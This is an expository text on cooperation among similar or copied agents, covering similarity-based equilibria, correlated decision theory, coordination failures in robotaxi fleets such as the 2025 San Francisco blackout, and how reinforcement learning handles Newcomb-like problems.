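Oesterheld and colleagues studied two agents that each see a single number before acting, a noisy measure of how much their policies differ. A separate owner chooses each agent's policy. In their simplest case, each policy is a threshold, and the agent cooperates if the number it sees is at or below its threshold and defects otherwise. That number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

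If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both cars always play Defensive. Suppose one owner lowers the threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so this car plays Defensive only if its noise is below 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. The other car, still at 1, plays Defensive 90% of the time. The first owner gains 0.2 by playing Aggressive more often and loses 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 because the other car does too, so the owner's payoff stays the same. The other car's cooperation falls half as much as the first car's. This is the same 1/2 as in the threshold for Δ, and the cars' payoffs are just enough to sustain cooperation. If the other car's cooperation were worth 3 instead of 2, the first owner would lose 0.1 by lowering the threshold.

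Like program equilibrium, this result is consistent with CDT, because an owner's choice of policy affects the reading that the other car receives. It also works with partial similarity, but it depends on how the noise is distributed. With the cars' payoffs and normally distributed noise, owners choose the same threshold in equilibrium. That threshold can't be above the peak of the noise distribution, so each car is Defensive at most half the time. The amount of noise doesn't matter, because owners can scale their thresholds to match.

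The way the difference is measured matters more. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any outcome giving both owners at least what they could guarantee themselves is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. With the cars' payoffs, for example, one car could always be Defensive while the other is Defensive only two-thirds of the time, for payoffs of about 1.33 and 2.33. For games like this one, they rule out such unequal results by requiring that the measure treat the two policies symmetrically, that copies look the most alike, and that a large difference reveal little about the other policy. The best equilibrium then gives both owners the same payoff.

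An experiment tested whether neural networks could learn to use a signal of how similar their opponent was to them. To cooperate or defect, a network had to learn a complicated function. Mutual cooperation gave each network a payoff of −1, and mutual defection gave each −5. The networks took turns improving their response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating with similar opponents benefits a network only if its opponent already does the same, and a randomly initialized network almost never does.

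The researchers then added a first stage that trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks. With this stage, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of the first stage but quickly became less cooperative when they trained against each other. The networks can therefore learn the equilibria, but in these experiments they needed the added first stage to do so.

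### When others may follow a deviation

Kundu and colleagues put similarity directly into the definition of an equilibrium. Suppose all players of a symmetric game use strategy s, and one of them considers switching to s′. With probability b, another player makes the same switch, and otherwise that player stays with s. For two players, s is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s),

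where u(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, and b·s′ + (1 − b)·s means playing s′ with probability b and s otherwise.

At b = 0 nobody follows, and the definition is that of a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 everyone follows, so the players must be using the shared strategy that is best for them, as in Roemer's simple version. If both cars are Aggressive, switching to Defensive changes a car's payoff from 1 to 2b, which is an improvement only when b is above 1/2. If both are Defensive, switching to Aggressive changes a car's payoff from 2 to 3 − 2b, which is an improvement only when b is below 1/2. In equilibrium, both cars are therefore Aggressive when b is below 1/2 and Defensive when it is above 1/2.

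The switch is this sharp because playing Defensive lowers a car's own payoff by 1 whatever the other car does. With the payoffs Hofstadter gave his friends, defecting gains $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector, so cooperation appears gradually under the definition above. Players cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which rises from 0 at b = 1/4 to 1 at b = 2/3.

Kundu and colleagues propose the concept mainly to describe how language models respond when told how similar they are to another player. They don't claim that an ideal agent would reason this way, since a causalist would reject it.

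Some games have no similarity equilibrium. In one of their examples, two sellers each choose a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2. At b = 0.45, the sellers always have a reason to change:

- From 5, dropping to 4 yields 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 4 = 5.1.
- From 4, dropping to 3 yields 4.1, and from 3, dropping to 2 yields 3.1.
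- From 2, raising the price to 5 yields 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 5 = 2.25.

This game has no equilibrium for any b between 0.4 and 0.5, even if the sellers randomize. When b is above 2/3, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 5.

One variant of rock-paper-scissors has no similarity equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1. A win is worth 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1. If both players choose rock, each does better by switching to paper, which yields 2 if the other stays with rock and 1 if the other also switches. If both randomize equally, they average 1/3, and each does better by settling on rock, which yields 1/3 if the other keeps randomizing and 1 if the other also settles on rock. Every symmetric game with two players and two acts does have a similarity equilibrium, so this problem can't arise for the cars.

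### More than two agents

Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much players can lose by being only similar and not identical. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in a game with n players. In a similarity equilibrium, each player gets at least the payoff from the best shared strategy minus

R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹).

Suppose a player considers switching to the best shared strategy. If each of the other n − 1 players follows independently with probability b, they all follow with probability bⁿ⁻¹. Otherwise, the player falls short of the best shared payoff by at most R. Switching therefore gives an expected payoff of at least the best shared payoff minus (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)R. If the equilibrium gave the player less than this, switching would be an improvement.

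For two cars with b = 0.9, the guarantee is 2 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.7. With ten players, the chance that all the others follow drops to 39%, so the formula allows a loss of up to 61% of the payoff range.

This is a worst case, and actual games differ in how much they depend on everyone following. In a public goods game, each player can put one unit into a pot, which grows by half and is then divided equally among all n players. Each follower adds 1.5/n to a contributor's payoff, whatever the others do, so contributing pays when b exceeds (n − 1.5)/(1.5(n − 1)). A different project might cost each contributor 1 and pay everyone 2 if all n players contribute, but nothing otherwise. If nobody is contributing to that project yet, starting to contribute pays only when 2bⁿ⁻¹ exceeds 1.

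| Players | Chance that all others follow at b = 0.9 | b needed for the shared pot | b needed for the all-or-nothing project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.66 | 0.993 |

Both kinds of cooperation require more similar agents as the group grows. The similarity required for the shared pot never rises above two-thirds, but the all-or-nothing project eventually requires near-perfect copies.

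### Disagreements about dependence

These theories show what follows from a given Δ or b but not how to find it. Suppose two engineers agree that if their car plays Defensive, the other car will do so with probability 90%. If their car plays Aggressive, the first engineer thinks the other car will play Defensive with probability 30%, and the second thinks 50%, so their estimates of Δ are 0.6 and 0.4. By the first engineer's estimate, Defensive scores 1.8 and Aggressive 1.6, so the car should play Defensive. By the second's, Defensive still scores 1.8 but Aggressive scores 2.0, so the car should play Aggressive.

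If the car plays Defensive, the encounter gives the engineers no evidence about the number they disagree on. For deterministic programs, that number may have no correct value, because the engineers, like FDT, must reason about what would follow from an output the program doesn't produce.

The engineers could instead compare the methods behind their estimates. Each method also makes predictions they can check, such as how other software releases behave in simulated encounters. They could give more weight to the method with the better record, or combine the most successful parts of both. This assumes that a method that predicts well where they can check it also predicts well where they can't. People usually justify relying on forecasts this way, but the assumption can fail in a particular case. The engineers should also limit how much they investigate, since Δ falls to zero once the car knows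 what the other one will do.

Small errors in Δ matter more when very many agents are involved. Treutlein discusses the idea that a vast universe probably contains many agents similar to us, whose choices correlate with ours although no signal can pass between us. Suppose you lose 1 by cooperating, and each of a million distant agents would give you 2 by cooperating. If Δ is only 0.001 for each of them, your cooperation raises the expected number of cooperators by 1,000 and the amount you expect to receive from them by 2,000. The same Δ could mean that each agent independently has a small chance of following you, so that about a thousand almost certainly do, or that there is one chance in a thousand that they all do.

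However, agents who share your goals may also follow you, and their cooperation can leave you worse off. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two equally common types of agent with different goals. Each agent can pursue its own type's goals, which is worth 3 to its type and nothing to the other, or choose a compromise worth 2 to both. If everyone is sure to choose as you do and there is only one other agent, you can expect 4 from compromising and 4.5 from pursuing your own goals. This is because the other agent has an even chance of sharing your goals, in which case its compromise gives you 2 instead of 3. With ten other agents, you can expect 22 from compromising and 18 from pursuing your own goals.

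When dependence is weak, how it differs between the two types determines the result. Each additional agent of your own type who chooses the compromise lowers your payoff by 1, and each additional agent of the other type who does so raises it by 2. Suppose there are a billion others, half of each type, and Δ is 0.001 for your own type. If Δ is 0.0006 for the other type, your expected payoff is about 100,000 higher if you choose the compromise. If it is 0.0004, your expected payoff is about 100,000 lower.

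## What happens when every car in a fleet makes the same choice?

When every car in a fleet makes the same choice, the result can be much worse than tests on single cars suggest. Robotaxi companies now run hundreds of cars with the same software in one city, and in some recent emergencies many of them stopped in the street at the same time. In the two-car dilemma, cars of the same make benefit from acting alike because both can play Defensive, but other encounters go well only if the cars do different things.

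### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. A car that is unsure can also ask a remote worker to confirm that it may cross, and it waits for the answer. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker gives advice without taking control.

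Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some lights had failed by noon, but for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for them. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

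Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably confused stops with cars. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

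Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and he called the event an "operational management failure".

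A rule can work for one car and fail for hundreds. The Voice of San Francisco puts the number of Waymo's remote assistants at about 70. Suppose all of them serve 800 cars in a blackout and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 140 requests a minute, so each car can get an answer at most once every 5.7 minutes. If cars drive for six minutes between requests, the assistants can just about keep up. If cars drive for only four minutes, each one waits about 1.7 minutes for an answer, and at two minutes the wait is 3.7 minutes. A single test car would wait 30 seconds in all these cases.

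The cars in this example do affect one another, because they share a queue. But each request delays any car behind it by less than half a second, so the effect is easy to overlook when judging one request at a time. The jam arises because the same rule leads hundreds of cars to send requests during the same blackout.

Waymo responded by changing the rule for the whole fleet. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reported this plan. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and an alert warns them when requests about dark lights suddenly increase. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The new policy gives each car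 information it couldn't observe itself, because a car at one dark light can't tell a broken signal from a citywide blackout.

### Failures that come all at once

A similar event happened in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026). 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a report written a hundred days later, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Each car then followed a rule meant to minimise risk by stopping where it was. This can be sensible for one car on a quiet street, but in Wuhan dozens of cars stopped on main roads, causing severe congestion and several rear-end collisions. Apollo Go resumed partial service in August but had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

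In a letter that KQED quotes, San Francisco's mayor complained that driverless cars had stopped in traffic lanes after the July 4 fireworks and trapped city shuttles. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars caused jams on flooded streets in November and that the company paused its service. Five days later, Waymo paused all service in the city before further storms arrived, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). The company made this second decision for the whole fleet before any car had reached a flooded street that day.

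Average failure rates don't show this kind of risk. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of getting stuck on a given evening. If the cars fail independently, about eight get stuck each evening, and almost never more than twenty. If they fail only through a shared fault, none gets stuck on 99 evenings out of 100, and all 800 get stuck on the other. The average is eight in both cases, but a company with enough staff to rescue twenty cars is prepared only for the first.

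According to the Chinese report, a draft national standard would require self-driving cars to rely on their own systems when the connection or remote help fails. This would make fleets less dependent on one server or one group of remote assistants. Cars with the same software would still make the same mistakes, just as Waymo's cars would all share any mistake in its new rule for blackouts.

### Careful driving on random days

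An experiment can also mislead a company when other people adapt to how its fleet usually behaves. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. The car has fewer accidents on careful days, which presumably outweighs the longer trips, so the company makes all its cars careful.

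Once drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, they may cut them off and refuse to give way. Trips would then take much longer than on the careful days of the experiment, and some of the safety benefit would disappear.

Bell and colleagues treat Newcomb's problem as a simple version of this situation, and their payoffs show what goes wrong. Suppose the car is aggressive on a share x of days, and other drivers know x but not today's style. An aggressive day is worth 10x on average, because drivers treat the car better the more often it is aggressive. A careful day is worth 5 more, or 5 + 10x.

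| Share of aggressive days | Value of a careful day | Value of an aggressive day | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | – | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | – | 10 | 10 |

In an experiment that splits the days evenly between careful and aggressive driving, careful driving scores 5 higher. If the company then switches to careful driving every day, its average falls from 7.5 to 5. Driving aggressively every day would have raised the average to 10. In the two-car dilemma, by contrast, aggression is the dominant act, but defensive driving is the better shared policy.

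Which policy is better depends on how strongly other drivers react. If the cars' reputation were worth kx instead of 10x, the average would be 5 + (k − 5)x, so always driving aggressively would be better only when k is above 5. But the experiment would show an advantage of 5 for careful days whatever k is, because it compares days on which the cars have the same reputation.

To estimate k, the company would have to change the driving style of a whole fleet, perhaps in some cities and not others, and wait for local drivers to notice. This test would be slow and would yield only one result per city. Bell and colleagues cite earlier reports that human drivers bully timid self-driving cars. Their example shows how bullying could make a test misleading, but it doesn't measure how large the effect of bullying is.

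Causal and evidential reasoning lead to the same choice for the company, as they do for a manufacturer choosing software. Bell and colleagues then ask which policies a learning algorithm would reach in such an environment.

### Two cars at a narrow bridge

Now suppose two cars of the same make arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge at the same moment. Each can go or wait, with these payoffs:

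| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| This car waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The two good outcomes require the cars to act differently, but deterministic copies with identical inputs can't. They either both go and crash, or both wait. Waiting is better, but if their inputs don't change, they will wait forever. Better reasoning wouldn't help, because both cars would still reach the same conclusion.

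A widely shared video from December 2025 showed three Waymo cars blocking a dead-end street. It looked like such a deadlock, but Waymo said two of the cars had touched at low speed while turning, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral*.

One way out is for each car to draw its own random number and go with probability p. The cars still share a policy, but their acts can now differ. Each car's expected payoff is

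p² × (−10) + p(1 − p) × 2 + (1 − p)p × 1 = 3p − 13p².

The average score is highest at p = 3/26 (about 11.5%), where it equals 9/52 (about 0.17). The cars then both wait 78% of the time, one crosses first 20% of the time, and they crash 1.3% of the time. In the standard models used in reinforcement learning, where only the act matters and not the policy behind it, there is always a best policy that doesn't randomise, but here every policy that doesn't randomise scores 0 or −10.

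The cars have to draw their random numbers independently. Software usually generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and two copies with the same seed get the same numbers. Both cars would then go with probability p, for an average payoff of −10p, so they would do best never to go.

Causal reasoning gives a slightly different probability. If a car treats the other car's probability of going, p, as fixed, going scores 2 − 12p and waiting scores p. Under the best shared policy, p = 3/26, going scores 0.62 and waiting scores 0.12, so the car does better by going. That policy is therefore not ratifiable, meaning that it sometimes takes an act that isn't best given that the agent follows it. Bell and colleagues point out that a policy shared by both players of a symmetric game is ratifiable exactly when the two players are in a Nash equilibrium. On the bridge, the only such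 policy is p = 2/13, or about 15.4%, where the two acts score the same. Both cars then average 2/13, and they crash 2.4% of the time.

The two probabilities differ because each car gets a higher payoff from crossing first than second. If both cars belonged to a company that counted the two payoffs equally, a successful crossing would be worth 1.5 per car whichever went first. Going would then score 1.5 − 11.5p and waiting 1.5p, which are equal at p = 3/26. Causal reasoning supports the best shared policy when all the acts serve the same payoff, as with the absent-minded driver.

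Being able to try again helps much more. Suppose that when both cars wait, they get another chance, and each delay reduces their later payoffs by 1%. Their best policy is to go with about 3% probability in each round. It takes about 16 rounds on average before either car moves, but the expected payoff rises to about 1.14.

### Using a label

The cars could avoid chance by using a visible difference between them. For example, if the bridge is on a slope, their software could send the car driving uphill first. One car then gets 2 and the other gets 1, for an average of 1.5 if each is equally likely to be driving uphill. This is almost nine times the payoff of the best random policy in a single round. Both cars still run the same program, but it gives different outputs because their inputs differ.

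Each car also has a selfish reason to obey the label if the other does. The uphill car gets 2 by going and 0 by waiting, while the downhill car gets 1 by waiting and −10 by going. Conitzer suggests that designers could let cars make selfish decisions while sharing all their data. This would be enough on the bridge, because the cars would only need to agree on which of them has the label.

If each car misreads the label with probability e, independently of the other, the average payoff falls to 1.5 − 13e(1 − e). With a 1% error rate, that is 1.37. When e reaches 3/26, using the label is no better than the best random policy for a single round.

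The choice of label also affects who benefits. Over many trips, a car will probably be uphill about half the time. A rule that favoured the lower registration number would also prevent deadlock, but some owners would nearly always get 2 and others nearly always 1. A robotaxi company that owns every car can ignore this, but private owners may care about it.

A central operator can assign roles too. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free certain cars first, which Smith thinks could be hard if the system treats each car as independent.

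### One telegram from twenty people

Hofstadter's telegram puzzle, known as the Platonia dilemma, extends the problem to twenty players, with a billion dollars for a lone sender. If everyone sends with probability p, the chance of exactly one telegram is

20 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹.

Hofstadter's twenty-sided die gives each person the best probability of sending a telegram, 1/20. Exactly one person then sends a telegram about 38% of the time, nobody does 36% of the time, and more than one person does 26% of the time. In larger groups the best chance of success levels off at about 37%, so private randomness never becomes reliable.

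A player who takes the others' choices as given has no reason to roll a die. Not sending a telegram wins nothing, so sending one can't hurt and may win the billion. If all twenty reason this way, they all send one and nobody wins. If they all roll the die instead, each has a 1.9% chance of the billion, worth about $19 million on average.

A label could again make success certain. If the players had a list of all twenty names, the first person in alphabetical order could send the telegram. But they would have to choose this rule without consulting one another, and some might pick the oldest player or sort by first name instead. Copies of one program would choose the same rule, provided they all had the same list and each could identify its own place on it.

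### When everyone gets the same directions

Cars can also get in each other's way by choosing the same route. In May 2026, empty Waymo cars kept driving into dead-end streets in an Atlanta neighbourhood. One resident thought 50 had come through in an hour, according to Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* attributes the repeated visits to a routing error. Waymo told the station that it positions cars in busy areas so they can respond quickly to demand.

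Shared directions can cause crowding even when the software has no errors. Suppose 1,000 drivers use the same navigation system, and two identical roads lead to their destination. Each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. If the system sends everyone down the same road, the trip takes 30 minutes, compared with 20 if the drivers split evenly. If it then sends the next group down whichever road was emptier last time, everyone moves to the other road and the trip still takes 30 minutes.

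Private randomness works almost perfectly here. If each driver tosses a coin, the average trip is less than a second longer than with an exact split. With 1,000 drivers, the tosses come out close to even, and a few extra cars on one side hardly matter. Small random variations do ruin the result in the Platonia dilemma, which requires exactly one sender.

With unequal roads, the best shared policy can again conflict with each driver's own interest. Suppose a long road always takes 30 minutes, while a short one takes 3 minutes for every 100 cars on it. The short road never takes more than 30 minutes, so a system that gives each driver the fastest route will send all 1,000 that way, and the trip will take 30 minutes. If a share s of the drivers takes the short road, the average time is

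s × 30s + (1 − s) × 30 = 30(1 − s + s²).

The average trip time is lowest at s = 1/2, when half the drivers take 15 minutes and half take 30, for an average of 22.5. If the system randomly picks who gets the 15-minute trip each day, every driver can expect to save 7.5 minutes per trip. But anyone it sends down the long road could save almost 15 minutes by ignoring the advice. Unlike the uphill rule at the bridge, which works even among selfish cars, this advice works only if those drivers follow it against their own interest that day, which a robotaxi company can program its cars to do.

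## Does learning from reward lead an agent to cooperate with its copy?

Learning from reward can lead an agent to cooperate with its copy or to defect, depending on what the copies share during training and what the learning algorithm credits for each payoff. A company can train its cars by reinforcement learning instead of programming their choices. The algorithm tries different acts, receives a number called a reward after each one, and comes to favour the acts that brought higher rewards. The designers don't have to choose between causal and evidential reasoning, but their training setup has much the same effect as choosing.

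### Crediting one act or both

Suppose two cars run the same software, which plays Defensive with probability θ. Write θ′ for that probability in the other car. With the payoffs used so far, a car's expected payoff is

1 + 2θ′ − θ.

This car's payoff rises by 2 when the other car plays Defensive and falls by 1 when this car plays Defensive itself. Training changes θ in small steps, in whichever direction seems to raise the payoff. If the algorithm treats θ′ as fixed, the payoff changes with θ at a rate of −1, so the algorithm lowers θ until both cars are always Aggressive. If the algorithm takes into account that θ′ always equals θ, the payoff is 1 + θ, which changes at a rate of +1, so the algorithm raises θ until both cars are always Defensive.

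Policy gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms, estimate this rate from experience. After each encounter, the algorithm multiplies the payoff by a weight for each act it credits. The weight is 1/θ for Defensive and −1/(1 − θ) for Aggressive. At θ = 0.5, the weights are +2 and −2, and the four outcomes below are equally likely if each car draws its own random numbers.

| This car, other car | Payoff | Update crediting this car's act | Update crediting both acts |
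|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive, Defensive | 2 | +4 | +8 |
| Defensive, Aggressive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggressive, Defensive | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| Aggressive, Aggressive | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| Average | 1.5 | −1 | +1 |

The third row accounts for most of the difference. A payoff of 3 requires one Aggressive act and one Defensive act, but an algorithm that credits only this car's act counts the whole 3 in favour of Aggressive.

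Pooling the cars' experience to train one program doesn't change the direction of learning if the company credits each act only with that car's own payoff. Each car contributes −1, so the shared software becomes Aggressive twice as fast. The company could instead compare versions of the software by their average payoff, without crediting individual acts. The average payoff is 1.5 when both cars use θ = 0.5 and 1.6 when both use θ = 0.6, so the company would keep the second version and try a higher θ next.

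An algorithm that credits single acts does learn to cooperate if the copies also share their random draws. Two cars with the same seed always act alike, so Defensive always earns 2 and Aggressive always earns 1. If the draws coincide in a fraction b of encounters and are independent in the rest, Defensive earns 2b − 1 more than Aggressive on average, so the algorithm learns to cooperate when b is above 1/2, the same threshold as for the dependence Δ. A shared seed makes cooperation learnable here, but it was harmful at the narrow bridge because the cars had to act differently there.

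### Repeating what has worked

An agent that took one box never finds out what two boxes would have given it, so it can't test a causal theory's claims about the act it didn't take. It can still keep track of what followed each act. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) shows that an agent facing a series of similar Newcomb problems ends up following EDT if it does whatever has been followed by high rewards, a rule often called the law of effect.

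Suppose the agent records, for each act a, the average reward it received after taking a. As the number of trials grows, this average approaches E[R | a], the expected reward given that the agent took a. EDT assigns this same score to a, so an agent that picks the act with the highest average picks the act EDT recommends.

Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove, and its assumptions deserve more attention than its proof. The agent has to try every act many times. The relation between acts and rewards has to stay the same as the agent's habits change, and it also has to hold during exploration, when the agent acts at random to learn what each act yields. If the predictor can foresee the agent's deliberate choices but not its coin tosses, an agent that learns by tossing coins will find the million equally often after either act, and taking two boxes will average $1,000 more than taking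 one.

The result also depends on whose experience is averaged. In the fleet described earlier, each car met only cars running its own release. The cautious release played Defensive 90% of the time, and the bold release played it 10% of the time. Defensive does better on average when the two releases' records are pooled, but Aggressive does better within each release's own records. If the company acted on the pooled averages by having both releases play Defensive 95% of the time, a car's act would no longer indicate its release, and Aggressive would average 1 more than Defensive in the pooled records too.

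### Repair robots

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) simulates the problem with two underwater robots at an oil field. Each robot has a leak to repair and can't communicate with the other. If both repair, each loses 2,000, and if neither does, each loses 3,000. If only one repairs, it loses 4,000 and the other loses 1,000. Adding 4,000 to these payoffs and dividing by 1,000 gives the payoffs of the two cars.

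In one version, modelled on Newcomb's problem, the partner's act matched the learning robot's with a fixed probability. One learner used SARSA, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of each act's value and moves it towards the latest result. Another averaged its past payoffs. Over 10,000 rounds, both learned to leave the leak alone when the match rate was low and to repair it when the rate was high. They switched at about 75%, where the SARSA learner chose at random. This is EDT's threshold for the cars, and the learners switched there because the simulation kept the match rate the same even when they were exploring.

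In the other version, the partner repaired with a fixed probability, whatever the learner did. A learner that received only its own payoff learned not to repair, while one that received the sum of both robots' payoffs learned to repair. The θ formula gives the same result, because the cars' payoffs add up to 2 + θ + θ′, which rises with θ even if θ′ stays fixed. Adding the payoffs makes the learner count its partner's losses as its own, so it has a reason to cooperate even with a partner that is nothing like it.

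Meyer and colleagues also analyzed a version in which one repairer is a person in a submarine, who would lose 1,000,000 by repairing alone. To maximize expected value, the person should go down only if they are at least 99.9% sure the robot will too.

### Selection among types

Evolution can favour cooperation without any individual learning. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), Brian Skyrms argued that the right framework for evolution among correlated players is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, a founding text of EDT.

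Skyrms (2002) briefly restates the argument in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*. If individuals pair up at random, every strategy meets the same mix of partners. A strategy's average success is a sum weighted by the unconditional probability P(s) of meeting a partner with strategy s, as in CDT's score for an act that has no influence on s. If a strategy tends to meet itself, the weights must be the probabilities of each partner given the strategy, P(s | a), as in EDT.

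Suppose some cars always play Defensive and others always play Aggressive, and the company builds more of whichever type earns more. If each car meets its own type with probability r and a random partner otherwise, Defensive cars earn 2r − 1 more than Aggressive ones, so they spread when r is above 1/2, whatever their share of the fleet. Skyrms derives Hamilton's rule the same way, defining relatedness as a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one. The reason cooperators meet each other doesn't matter. Hamilton wrote that they might be relatives, might recognise one another, or might carry a gene that also makes them settle in the same places.

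Skyrms also corrects a shortcut Hamilton once used, adding to each player's payoff the partner's payoff multiplied by their relatedness. For clones, this means adding the partner's full payoff, as in the summed payoffs of the repair robots. Suppose cooperators get 3 each, defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 7 while its partner gets 1. The payoffs sum to 8 when one player defects and 6 when both cooperate, so the shortcut implies that defectors can invade a population of cooperating clones. But clones always meet their own type, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation spreads. Giving learners the sum of their payoffs therefore cannot always replace taking their correlation into account.

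Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, let selection act on ways of reasoning. They matched predictors at random with two types of player. One type takes its own predictability into account when it calculates expected utility, and so takes one box. The other ignores its predictability and takes both. Predictors can see a player's type and predict its choice from it, and evolution favours the first type. Albert and Heiner add a causal analysis to show that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causes. A player's type precedes the prediction and affects both the prediction and the choice, so a causal decision theorist can agree that it is better to be the first type while still holding that, once the boxes are filled, it is better to take both.

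Selection among types and learning within a type can have opposite effects. Cars with the cautious release average 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and cars with the bold release average 1.1, so a company that keeps its best-performing release will keep the cautious one. If that release then keeps learning from its own acts, with separate random draws, it will become more Aggressive. The net effect depends on how often the company compares releases and how fast each release learns between comparisons.

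### When rewards depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the act. To study problems like Newcomb's, Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process. It consists of

- a set of states S and a set of acts A
- a transition rule T(s, a, π), which gives the probabilities of the next state
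- a reward rule R(s, a, s′, π), where s′ is the next state
- a discount factor γ, which gives later rewards less weight.

Both rules add the policy π, so the outcome can depend on how likely the agent was to take each act as well as on the act it took.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs as the example of careful and aggressive driving days. If the agent's policy takes one box with probability x, taking one box yields 10x on average and taking both yields 5 + 10x. Suppose an agent starts at x = 0.5 and keeps its estimate of each act's value up to date. It estimates 5 for one box and 10 for both, so it takes one box less often. At x = 0.1 the estimates are 1 and 6. Once it always takes both boxes, they are 0 and 5, and the agent gets 5 per round. Always taking one box would have given it 10. The agent compared the two acts correctly at every stage, but the value of both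 fell as it took one box less often.

If the predictor instead foresaw the agent's actual choice 90% of the time, the same agent would learn to take one box. Taking one box would yield 9 on average and taking both would yield 6, however often the agent usually takes one box. Bell and colleagues note that this more familiar version can be written as an ordinary Markov decision process. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program's random choices can be hard to predict even though anyone with its source code can work out their probabilities.

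Their main theorem concerns value-based agents, which estimate the value of each act in each state and choose by those estimates. It requires two things of the agent:

- The chance that it takes an act with a noticeably lower estimate than the best one shrinks to zero.
- If its policy settles down, its estimates approach the true values under that policy.

If the agent's policy then converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every act the agent might take under it is best given that the agent follows that policy.

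To see why, suppose the agent settled on a policy that kept taking act a, although act b yielded more under that policy. The estimates would become accurate, so b's estimate would eventually stay above a's. The probability of taking a would then approach zero, which contradicts the assumption. Bell and colleagues show that common algorithms such as SARSA and Q-learning meet the second condition if they try every act infinitely often, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment that changes only slightly when the policy does.

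For a car that plays against its own policy with separate random draws, always playing Aggressive is the only ratifiable policy, because mutual aggression is the game's only Nash equilibrium. If a value-based agent's policy converges, it must therefore converge to always playing Aggressive. The theorem doesn't cover policies that never converge, and some pairs of learners cooperate for long periods because their errors become linked during training.

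An agent that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes are equally good. Any policy that never randomises meets this condition, including always taking one box and always playing Defensive. A car that stops exploring early might keep playing Defensive simply because it no longer tries Aggressive.

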